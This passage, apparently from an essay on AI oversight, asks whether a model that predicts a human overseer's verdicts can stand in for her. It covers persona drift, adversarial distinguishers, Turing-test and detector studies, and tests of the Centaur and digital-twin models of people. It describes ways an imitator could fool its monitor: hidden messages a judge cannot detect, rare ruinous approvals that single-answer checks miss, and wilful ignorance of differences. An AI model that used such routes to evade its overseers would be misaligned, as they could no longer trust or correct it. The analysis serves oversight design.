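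| Intervention | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder of the role | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Full description of the role again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| Instructions about the behaviour that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

No intervention stopped the drift. Each segment could still pass as something a student might say, and a reader would notice the change only by comparing a later segment with the beginning. The experiment doesn't measure how far the models moved from a real person, because Leins and colleagues had no real students for comparison. A real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation goes on, but that seems unlikely to fully explain a fall of almost three quarters.

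A simulated person's self-reports can fail to show the drift. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD for 18 turns and fill in a questionnaire about themselves along the way. The self-reports hardly changed, but between turns 6 and 18, outside ratings of their behaviour fell by 3.5 points out of 36 for the strongest version of the role and by 2.4 for the moderate one. The raters were language models here too, but their scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 shorter texts.

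A test of a predicted overseer's stated principles may look perfect at round 1,000 even though the forecasts of her decisions have changed. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a simulated person the same questions about concerns, emotions and motives at intervals, and computing how far the answers have moved from the first ones. A designer who uses such questions should also check whether the predicted decisions have changed.

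Drift also depends on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the default helpful character of AI assistants, rather than an assigned role, through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in those about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Long tests on routine work could therefore miss drift that appears on other subjects. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses another possible cause of drift, which is that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. If that is right, the predicted overseer may slowly turn into the model's ordinary assistant character.

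Training on real records seems to reduce drift in simulated speakers. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify each speaker from their words. This accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 between the early and late parts of a meeting for models given only a written description of each speaker, and by 0.080 for models trained on the meetings. The trained models' speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, so drift towards a bland average isn't inevitable.

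### Asking at the right moments

If a random coin decides when to ask the overseer, nearly all of her time goes to ordinary decisions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that decides when to ask by comparing several models of her. It keeps every model that explains her past answers well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks her with the remaining probability.

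Suppose one model gives "approve" 90% and "refuse" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves 60% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, and asks the remaining 30%. In the backup example, suppose one model predicts silence in every round and another accounts for the remark not having been made yet. In round 1 they differ by one percentage point, so the imitator asks 1% of the time. By round 100 the first model gives silence 100% and the second gives it zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. This method catches the missing remark as long as at least one of the models the imitator treats as plausible accounts for it.

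Cohen and colleagues tried the design on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. It consulted her about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The researchers also proved that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. But the bound is so loose that, with the toy problem's settings, it doesn't rule out events that are rare in any ordinary sense. The proof also assumes that one of the models is exactly right about the person, which they concede is unrealistic in many settings. Running and comparing so many models would also take a lot of computation.

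Designers can also have the system ask the overseer more often when the stakes are high. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is high-stakes and the system makes a million decisions a day. If it asks her only about a random 0.001% of decisions, she sees a high-stakes one about once in 27 years. If it also asks about every high-stakes decision, she gets ten extra questions a day, which doubles her work, and she answers 299 of them within a month. The system also has to wait for each answer before it acts. An auditor who wants the overall error rate must keep the extra consultations separate, since they aren't a random sample. Picking out the high-stakes decisions still requires forecasting what she would mind.

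This does little about a gradual decline, in which no single round has high stakes. To detect one, the overseer has to compare the present state of the job with an earlier one. Leins and colleagues got their best result from a monitor that compared each student's current behaviour with ratings from the first four turns, but they found that waiting for a measured change was no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. One explanation they offer is that a trigger can respond only after the drift has built up. An overseer could review a job every thousand rounds against a record of its starting state. A job of a million rounds would need a thousand such reviews, each probably longer than an ordinary consultation, because she would be looking for a change too small to notice in any one round.

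## Using a judge to tell predicted behaviour from real behaviour

An overseer who compares a long job with its starting state is looking for a change that no single answer shows. Designers can give part of this search to a judge, also called a distinguisher or discriminator, which can be a person or a program. The judge compares many real answers with many predicted ones and tries to tell which are which. Designers can also train a predictor to fool the judge, hoping that a predictor indistinguishable from the overseer is as safe to follow as she is.

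### Training an imitator against a distinguisher

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes how to train two models against each other. For an overseer's answers, the method needs an imitator, which writes answers, and a distinguisher, which estimates the probability that a person wrote a given answer. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The designers collect some of the overseer's real answers.
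2. The imitator answers questions of the same kind. It gets random numbers as an extra input, so that its answers can vary as hers do.
3. The distinguisher receives a mixture of real and imitated answers and gives each one a probability of being real.
4. The designers adjust the distinguisher so that it gives real answers higher probabilities and imitated answers lower ones.
5. They adjust the imitator so that the distinguisher gives its answers higher probabilities.
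6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.

In the ideal case, the imitator can keep improving until it gives every answer exactly as often as the overseer does. The best distinguisher then gives every answer a 50% probability of being real. Before that point, the best distinguisher compares how often each source gives the answer, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes as a local balance between two densities. For example, if the overseer refuses 2% of purchases and the imitator refuses 1%, a refusal has a two-thirds probability of being hers.

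### How often the best possible judge is right

Suppose a judge sees one answer, which is equally likely to come from the overseer or the imitator. The best strategy is to name the source that gives this answer more often. A judge who does so is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two sources. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the overseer and the imitator give answer *x*, then

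*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The rule follows because this judge is right with probability ½ Σ max(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)), and the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference. Over all answers, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to *d*.

Take the overseer who approves 90% of purchases, approves 8% with changes and refuses 2%, and a pseudo-genie that always predicts "approve". Their probabilities differ by 10, 8 and 2 percentage points, so *d* is half the sum of these, or 10%, and the best judge is right 55% of the time. This judge attributes every plain approval to the pseudo-genie and everything else to the overseer. It is right about all of the pseudo-genie's answers and 10% of the overseer's, which averages 55%.

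A judge who sees more verdicts from the same source can do much better. The overseer would approve 20 purchases in a row only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). For batches of 20 verdicts, *d* is therefore about 88%, and the best judge is right 94% of the time.

The judge also needs to see the facts that matter to the overseer. A calibrated predictor that samples its answers matches her overall rates, so if the judge sees only the verdicts, *d* is zero and the judge can only guess. A judge who also saw what bothers her about particular purchases could tell its verdicts from hers.

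The distance also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. If the overseer always writes "OK" and the imitator always writes "Okay", *d* is 100% even though the difference is harmless. But if the imitator copies her perfectly except that it approves a ruinous plan once in a million decisions, *d* is only one in a million. The best judge of single answers is then right 50.00005% of the time, so training against that judge would put almost no pressure on the imitator to stop approving such plans.

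### The serotonin problem

In April 2016, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether a distinguisher could check a simulation of an entire person. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how someone could tell a genie to scan a human brain and run a simulation of it that isn't insane. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow and no simulation will do exactly what the original would have done. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. As an example of an unacceptable one, he described a simulated person who becomes a psychopath because of a slight, systematic error in modelling serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

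Tests of small parts can miss such an error. Suppose a million synapses (junctions between nerve cells) each release slightly the wrong amount of serotonin. If the errors all go the same way, they add up to a million times the size of one error, but if they are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically only about a thousand times that of one error. Someone examining a single synapse would see an equally small error in both cases.

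Yudkowsky still wanted the genie to test small parts of the brain, because testing whole brains could mean creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later. He hoped it could check neurons and their connections, up to about two cortical columns (small blocks of brain tissue), and be justifiably confident about the rest.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano suggested counting a simulation as adequate if its inputs and outputs are hard to distinguish from those of the real system. He would test this by setting a modeller against an equally competent distinguisher, which would have to be able to learn to detect the relevant differences. Christiano guessed that he would call such learning "probably easy if the agent is powerful and the difference is really important", and that Yudkowsky would call it "way too hard to count on".

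Yudkowsky was less pessimistic than that. Yudkowsky (2016) called the approach promising, and said that the adversarial training of neural networks gave him hope that it would work in practice. He then listed three ways it could fail:

- The AI might in effect manage not to know about inconvenient differences. A system can satisfy the requirement "no differences you know about" by looking less carefully.
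- A limited AI that can't compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains would have to test small pieces of brain. These tests could miss differences that together give the simulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia.
- An equally able judge might always find some difference, especially if the simulation runs fast enough to be worth having. The test would then fail good and bad simulations alike.

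A separate distinguisher helps with wilful ignorance, because its training rewards it for finding differences between predicted and real behaviour. But it can only find differences that show up in the data it receives, so the AI it is checking shouldn't choose that data. Christiano suggested also giving the distinguisher intermediate results and measurements from the simulated brain, though he doubted this would help much.

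He agreed that a judge who always finds some difference would be a big problem, and thought this was one reason adversarial models are so finicky to train. If a sane simulation and a psychopathic one both differ detectably from the original every time, the judge's success rate, *d*, is 100% for both and can't show which is better.

Christiano noted that this problem doesn't arise if the output is a single bit, such as "yes" or "no". In that case, *d* is just the difference between how often the two sources output "yes", so there is no room for harmless traces. This favours using a distinguisher on a pseudo-genie, whose predictor often needs to forecast only "approve" or "refuse". If the predictor also writes a page of reasons in the overseer's style, the problem returns, because that text has plenty of room for harmless traces.

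Christiano also raised the opposite worry, that an equally able judge might not be able to tell a poor simulation from a good one. His example was a simulation whose output contains a hidden message that no judge can detect.

### When the imitator can't do what the person does

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. He rejected the idea because most realistic machines can't copy a person exactly in any rich activity, and their closest copy may be a bad one.

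Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

The arithmetic supports Christiano. Suppose a judge sees one attempt by the person and one by the robot, and has to say which is which. If the robot always fails the way a person does, the judge has to guess only when the person also fails, which happens 5% of the time, and is right 97.5% of the time overall. If the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, the judge has to guess only when both fail, which happens in one pair in 400, and is right 99.9% of the time. A robot rewarded for fooling the judge therefore does better by always failing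 than by usually stacking slowly.

Predicted verdicts could have the same problem. Suppose an overseer usually writes careful legal objections and occasionally writes "fine by me". An imitator that can't reproduce her legal reasoning can still copy "fine by me" perfectly, so training against a distinguisher may push it towards careless approvals. The designers would rather it produced a clumsy objection, even though she would never have written one like it.

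Christiano thought the sensible response was to replace direct imitation with maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He was still interested in fixing direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

### Scoring the probability of the real answer

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with what it calls retrodiction, in which the imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers and is scored on the probability it gave the person's actual answer.

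A distinguisher can reveal when an imitator is bad in absolute terms. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles in the training set and the imitator can't, a distinguisher can detect this failure by checking the solutions, even if it can't solve the puzzles either. Retrodiction gives a less clear warning, because a low score may mean either that the imitator is poor or that the person is hard to predict. Adversarial training also allows an imitator to get a good score whenever an efficient way of imitating the person exists. No comparable guarantee is known for retrodiction, because producing a realistic answer can be easier than calculating how probable an answer was.

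A distinguisher doesn't penalise differences it can't detect. The page's example is a person who sends photographs of cat drawings and an imitator whose photographs also contain hidden messages. If the distinguisher can't find the messages, the imitator gets a perfect score. Retrodiction does penalise the imitator, because any probability it gives to pictures with messages leaves less for the person's real pictures. But the penalty is small if the messages are rare. An imitator that gives them 1% of its probability loses only about 0.01 nats per picture.

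Retrodiction suits short verdicts, since the imitator only has to give a few probabilities. Christiano's rare consultations supply the real answers that retrodiction needs. A distinguisher is more useful for long answers and whole jobs, where probabilities are harder to calculate but a program can still check for particular faults.

### Untrained people as judges

The Turing test is the best-known experiment of this kind. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each five-minute round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The researchers told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and others to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and writes very short replies.

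| Machine | Share of rounds in which interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the role | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the role | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the role | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

An interrogator who could find no difference between GPT-4.5's messages and a person's would be right half the time. Against GPT-4.5 with the role, interrogators were right only 27% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. They were responding to a real difference but misread what it meant, so the top figure doesn't mean that the messages were indistinguishable.

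Most interrogators made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. They did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its instructions. An auditor who reads a log can't test the witness in these ways. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge from transcripts alone. They used 500 transcripts from an earlier test in which each interrogator spoke to one witness and said whether it was a person or a machine. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, but 109 students who read the transcripts were right only 48.6% of the time. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of its transcripts, but judged real people to be human in only 58% of theirs. Some of the gap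 in accuracy may come from differences between the groups, since the researchers had recruited the interrogators through social media and the students at a university.

People don't seem to benefit much from longer transcripts, though in theory they should, because the best possible judge can ignore the extra text. Rathi's readers did worse on longer transcripts, perhaps because interrogators had ended conversations early when the answer was clear. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people judged simulated group discussions. So a reviewer may miss a difference even when a longer log contains more evidence of it.

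### Practised readers and trained programs

Programs have since found differences that the interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested a range of programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The interrogators had judged 54.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.4% for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

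The two programs had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time about machines without the teenage role but only 59.0% of the time about those with it, while the role made little difference to GPTZero. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59.0% on ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 identified every time. GPTZero learned the statistical patterns of popular language models, which ELIZA's text lacks. A distinguisher trained against one predictor may likewise miss a much cruder fault in another. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' writing.

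Some people are also excellent at detecting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had readers label articles as human or machine-written. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing did about as well as chance on a first batch of 60 articles, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. One reader who edited machine-written text every day was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience. The majority vote of these five was wrong about only one of 300 articles, though they had no training or feedback on their mistakes.

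The practised readers noticed words that models overuse, formulaic structures and vague, optimistic endings. The others suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. Even practised readers can depend too much on one clue. One of the five caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, because the reader took informality as a sign of a human author. When the researchers had o1-pro disguise its style, this reader caught none. A majority of the group still identified every one of the disguised articles, while GPTZero caught fewer than half.

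Experience was less useful in Jones and Bergen's chats, where neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently affected judges' accuracy. The chats were short, and using a chatbot often is different from editing its prose professionally.

| Text | Untrained people | Practised people | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute chats | 55% | No consistent advantage | 89% |
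| Newspaper and magazine articles | About 52% | About 94% alone, 99.7% by majority vote | About 98% |

The figures are the share of judgements that were correct, and guessing would score 50%. For articles, the figures for untrained people and for practised people judging alone come from the first batch, which had no disguised text. The other two figures cover all 300 articles. The best program was Pangram, another commercial detector.

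### Judges who know the person

These judges all assessed whether any human wrote the text. A pseudo-genie has to match one particular overseer, so its judge should know her. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to build imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers then ranked the real answers alongside the imitated ones. The strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one model's answers significantly above the real ones, while the friends put the real answers first most often.

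Training the model on the messages mostly improved its everyday style, while looking up relevant old messages helped more with matching opinions and preferences. A judge who knows how the overseer writes but not what she thinks could therefore approve an imitation that gets her opinions wrong.

Other imitations have done better with people who know the target. *IMPersona* (2025) reports that models with training and a memory of the person's past were mistaken for that person in up to 44% of cases, compared with 25% for a model given only instructions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chat with the researcher and an imitation at the same time. Thirteen correctly identified the researcher. With so few rounds, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%, so the result can't show whether the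 imitation would pass. The rules also banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, which would probably have helped friends most.

The overseer is the obvious judge for a pseudo-genie, as long as she doesn't remember the verdicts she gave. A close colleague is the next best choice. An outside auditor starts in the same position as Guo's strangers and needs a long record of the overseer's past decisions to do much better.

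### Fooling the judge and getting the answer right

A predictor can become harder to detect and less accurate at the same time. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users or groups of similar users. They then trained a program to tell these replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the program was right at least 85% of the time. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and relevant old posts made the replies harder to detect. After further efforts to disguise the replies, the program was still generally right 70% to 80% of the time.

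In the last stage, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every message. The researchers used one program to choose the reply most likely to pass as human, and another to choose the reply closest in meaning to the person's real reply. They measured closeness with a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Site | Description of the user only | Reply most likely to pass as human | Reply closest in meaning |
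|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The two methods chose the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The models could often produce a reply closer to the person's meaning, but selecting for a human style missed it. Designers couldn't select the closest reply in practice, because identifying it requires the person's real reply. Most of the models were small, and a stronger one might do better on both measures.

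The conflict probably arose because the detector compared the replies with human writing in general, so a reply that sounded human but expressed the wrong opinion could pass. A distinguisher for a pseudo-genie should therefore receive the question along with the answer, and its real examples should be the overseer's own decisions in similar cases. Otherwise training may produce a predictor that sounds like the overseer but approves things she would reject.

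### Finding the differences that matter

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple program can distinguish a machine's answers from people's even when both are correct. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, and explained what a character was thinking. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks. The program then used twelve features, such as length, typos and punctuation, to tell which of two answers came from a person. It was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

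More than 3,800 people judged the same pairs, one pair each. They did better than chance, but were worse at spotting answers written by GPT-5 than by GPT-4. One reason is that they still treated length as a sign of a machine, which helped them spot GPT-4's answers but not GPT-5's. GPT-5 was a much better judge than they were, but less reliable at explaining its choices. Its explanations listed detail and readability as signs of a machine, although it tended to judge detailed, readable answers to be human.

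In the 2016 exchange, Yudkowsky worried that a judge would always find something. Trained programs came close to this, as they kept finding traces in good answers. Christiano expected a powerful judge to find the important differences. None of these experiments contradicts him, but they hardly test his claim, because the researchers didn't plant a dangerous answer among the good ones to see whether the judge would find it.

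Designers could run that test themselves. They could make two copies of 1,000 real verdicts, changing ten refusals of harmful plans to approvals in the first and only the punctuation in the second. A judge who sees one case at a time could correctly distinguish the first copy from the real verdicts at most 50.5% of the time, but might distinguish the second nearly every time. If the designers ranked the copies by how hard they are to detect, the one with the dangerous approvals would come first.

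A better arrangement divides the work between a program and the overseer. The designers first reduce each answer to its verdict, so that style can't reveal which answers are predicted. The program then searches for kinds of cases in which the predicted verdicts differ from the real ones, and the overseer looks at examples and says which differences she would mind. She should see the cases and verdicts themselves, because GPT-5's example suggests that a program can find a real difference but describe it wrongly. The program still needs enough of her real verdicts on each kind of case, and there may be none for the rarest kinds.

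## How accurate current models of people are, and how their errors came to light

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about predictors in 2015, neither could point to a machine that predicted people across many kinds of situation. Researchers have since built several. Most looked accurate in their first tests, but later tests found errors that the accuracy figures had not shown. Christiano expected bad predictions to be easy to recognise, so how people found each error matters as well as how large it was.

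### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers collected the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them out in plain English. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose in each round and how many points it gave. The researchers then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained them to predict the choices.

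Researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored its predictions of people's choices by average surprisal, in nats, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular experiments. A model that always gave the real choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44) would score 0.44, and the other two scores correspond to 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

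Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that Centaur predicted behaviour with up to 64% accuracy across a series of experiments. The paper by Binz and colleagues gives 64% for only one test, in which Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games. The match with the figure above is a coincidence. In the same test, Centaur predicted an artificial player's moves correctly only 35% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned something specific to people.

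Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, which replaced a familiar story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model scored 0.61 (lower is better). In another, which added a third slot machine, Centaur scored 0.42 and a specialised model scored 0.98. The researchers had also kept logic problems out of the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 on these, better than Llama's 1.92, but 1.65 corresponds to giving the answer a person actually chose a probability of only 19%. These results count against the idea that a predictor fails as soon as a situation looks new, though the first two changes are mild compared with the novel cases that worried Yudkowsky.

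*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the paper, also examined how long people took to choose. A formula that used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 40% using Llama's uncertainty and 38% using that of the specialised models. Centaur's uncertainty therefore seems to partly match people's hesitation, which would be useful in a system that has to decide when to ask.

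### Running the predictor on its own answers

In most of these tests, Centaur received the participant's real earlier choices before it predicted the next one. A pseudo-genie's predictor rarely receives such data, because its history consists mostly of its own predictions.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why it matters whether a model predicts each choice from the participant's earlier choices or has to play alone. Suppose one slot machine pays more often for 50 rounds and another pays more often for the next 50. A participant chooses the first machine through round 53, then notices the change and switches to the second. A trivial model that always predicts "the same as last time" is wrong about round 54 and right about nearly all the others. If it has to play alone, it keeps choosing the first machine and differs from the participant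 in 47 of the 100 rounds.

Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues tested it on a task with one such switch, it adapted only weakly. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama was worse at predicting the next choice, but it switched more as it should when it played alone. The extra training had therefore improved the forecasts but made the behaviour less realistic, as judged against a simple learning formula rather than real people.

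The researchers used human data for a task in which people have either one or six free choices left. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they find out. Centaur didn't show this difference, and its choices didn't improve over the six rounds as people's did. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own on the same kind of task and reported that it succeeded, earning 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and exploring to a similar degree. Similar scores are weak evidence of similar behaviour, since two players can reach the same score by making very different choices.

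Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by a rule they must work out from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people.

### Changed instructions and impossible memories

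Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of a task at all. They took the four tasks on which it had matched people best and altered the text in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the list of choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

A person told to press J every time would do so, so a good predictor should forecast J. Given that instruction, Centaur still predicted the choices that people had made under the original instructions, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the list of choices, it beat them on two. Its predictions were worse than with the original text in every case, so it had made some use of the instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies largely on statistical patterns, such as whether a person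 tends to repeat or alternate answers.

Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* provides similar evidence. Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when it wasn't given earlier choices.

For a pseudo-genie, this shortcut would be dangerous. Suppose an overseer has approved forty orders from a supplier, and her company then bans the supplier. A predictor that relies on her past approvals will forecast a forty-first. This resembles Yudkowsky's barrels, except that the predictor has been given information about the ban, so its forecast is unreasonable as well as absurd. Christiano expected a competent predictor to avoid such errors, but Centaur made them while setting records for accuracy. Centaur is only one model, built on a 2024 system that newer ones have far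 surpassed, and Liu and Ding do not think the general approach is hopeless.

Other errors took hardly any analysis to find. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article by O'Grady (2025), reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of a human mind and so shows "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple changes or absurd instructions.

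Centaur could remember 256 digits, which anyone would recognise as inhuman. Its training data included people's results on digit-span tests, but its good average scores did not reveal the error, which was found only when someone tested it with a very long list.

Much of the criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's choices is a sign of matching their mental processes. A pseudo-genie doesn't need to explain how people think. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold is extremely useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The mechanism matters to an overseer mainly because a model that matches people's choices in one situation may not match them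 in another.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

A model can predict the result of an experiment rather than one person's next choice, for example how many more people will pay a bill on time if they get a reminder letter. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested GPT-4 on this task. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that they found GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so for those GPT-4 could not have been repeating results it had read.

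The same review describes a later test on economic field experiments. Models could predict many of the outcomes, but did poorly on experiments involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

A model can get the direction and order of effects right and still be far wrong about their size. If it predicts effects of 4, 8 and 12 percentage points and the real effects are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is double the real effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models tended to overestimate effects.

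*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) warns against another inference. Suppose that 60% of people pay on time without a letter, and a simulated population pays at the same rate, with the right differences between young and old. A real letter raises the rate to 63%, but the simulated letter raises it to 75%. The simulation's realism before the letter was no evidence that it could predict the letter's effect. Similarly, an overseer's ordinary approvals may be poor evidence of how she will react when something changes.

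Peng and colleagues found an example of how familiar experiments can mislead. People tend to stay with whatever option they already have, which psychologists call the default effect. Simulated people showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a new one designed for the study. The models had probably learned about the classic result from their training text, so testing them on it measured memory as much as prediction. Telling the two apart required a new experiment with new participants.

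### Digital twins

A pseudo-genie has to predict one particular overseer, so the most relevant tests are of models that imitate individuals. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Peng and colleagues report that these simulations answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as people repeat their own answers later. They note that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews revealed about the test questions.

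*Twin-2K-500* (2025) offers a public dataset of the same type, with over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Each digital twin built from it is a language model with one person's answers in its prompt. On questions outside the prompt, the twins were 87% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers.

Both results sound close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Peng and colleagues then invited members of this panel back for 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics such as sharing false news and applying for jobs, and many of the studies used material no model could have seen before. The researchers calculated accuracy by dividing the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1.

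| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a seven-point scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.001 |

The twins' predictions were about 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers and 73% for a model given no information about the person. Adding five hundred of a person's answers therefore raised the accuracy of individual predictions by only about two percentage points. It did more to improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high ones, but the correlation was still weak at 0.197.

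The twins' answers were also too alike, varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins were supposed to copy. Peng and colleagues calculate that even the twins' average answer was only about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

The errors were also systematic. The twins' answers were more socially acceptable, better informed and more rational than people's. They were more accepting of algorithms that choose whom to hire, showed less concern that targeted advertising invades privacy, and generally described technology as a safe tool under human control. A predictor with that bias would tend to overestimate how much an overseer trusts her machines. This could do real harm if a system used the predictor's forecasts to decide whether it may act with less supervision,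 and an auditor who read one such predicted approval would find nothing strange in it.

Better models may reduce these errors, but the results don't suggest they will do so automatically. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, among others, and got their highest correlation, 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1.

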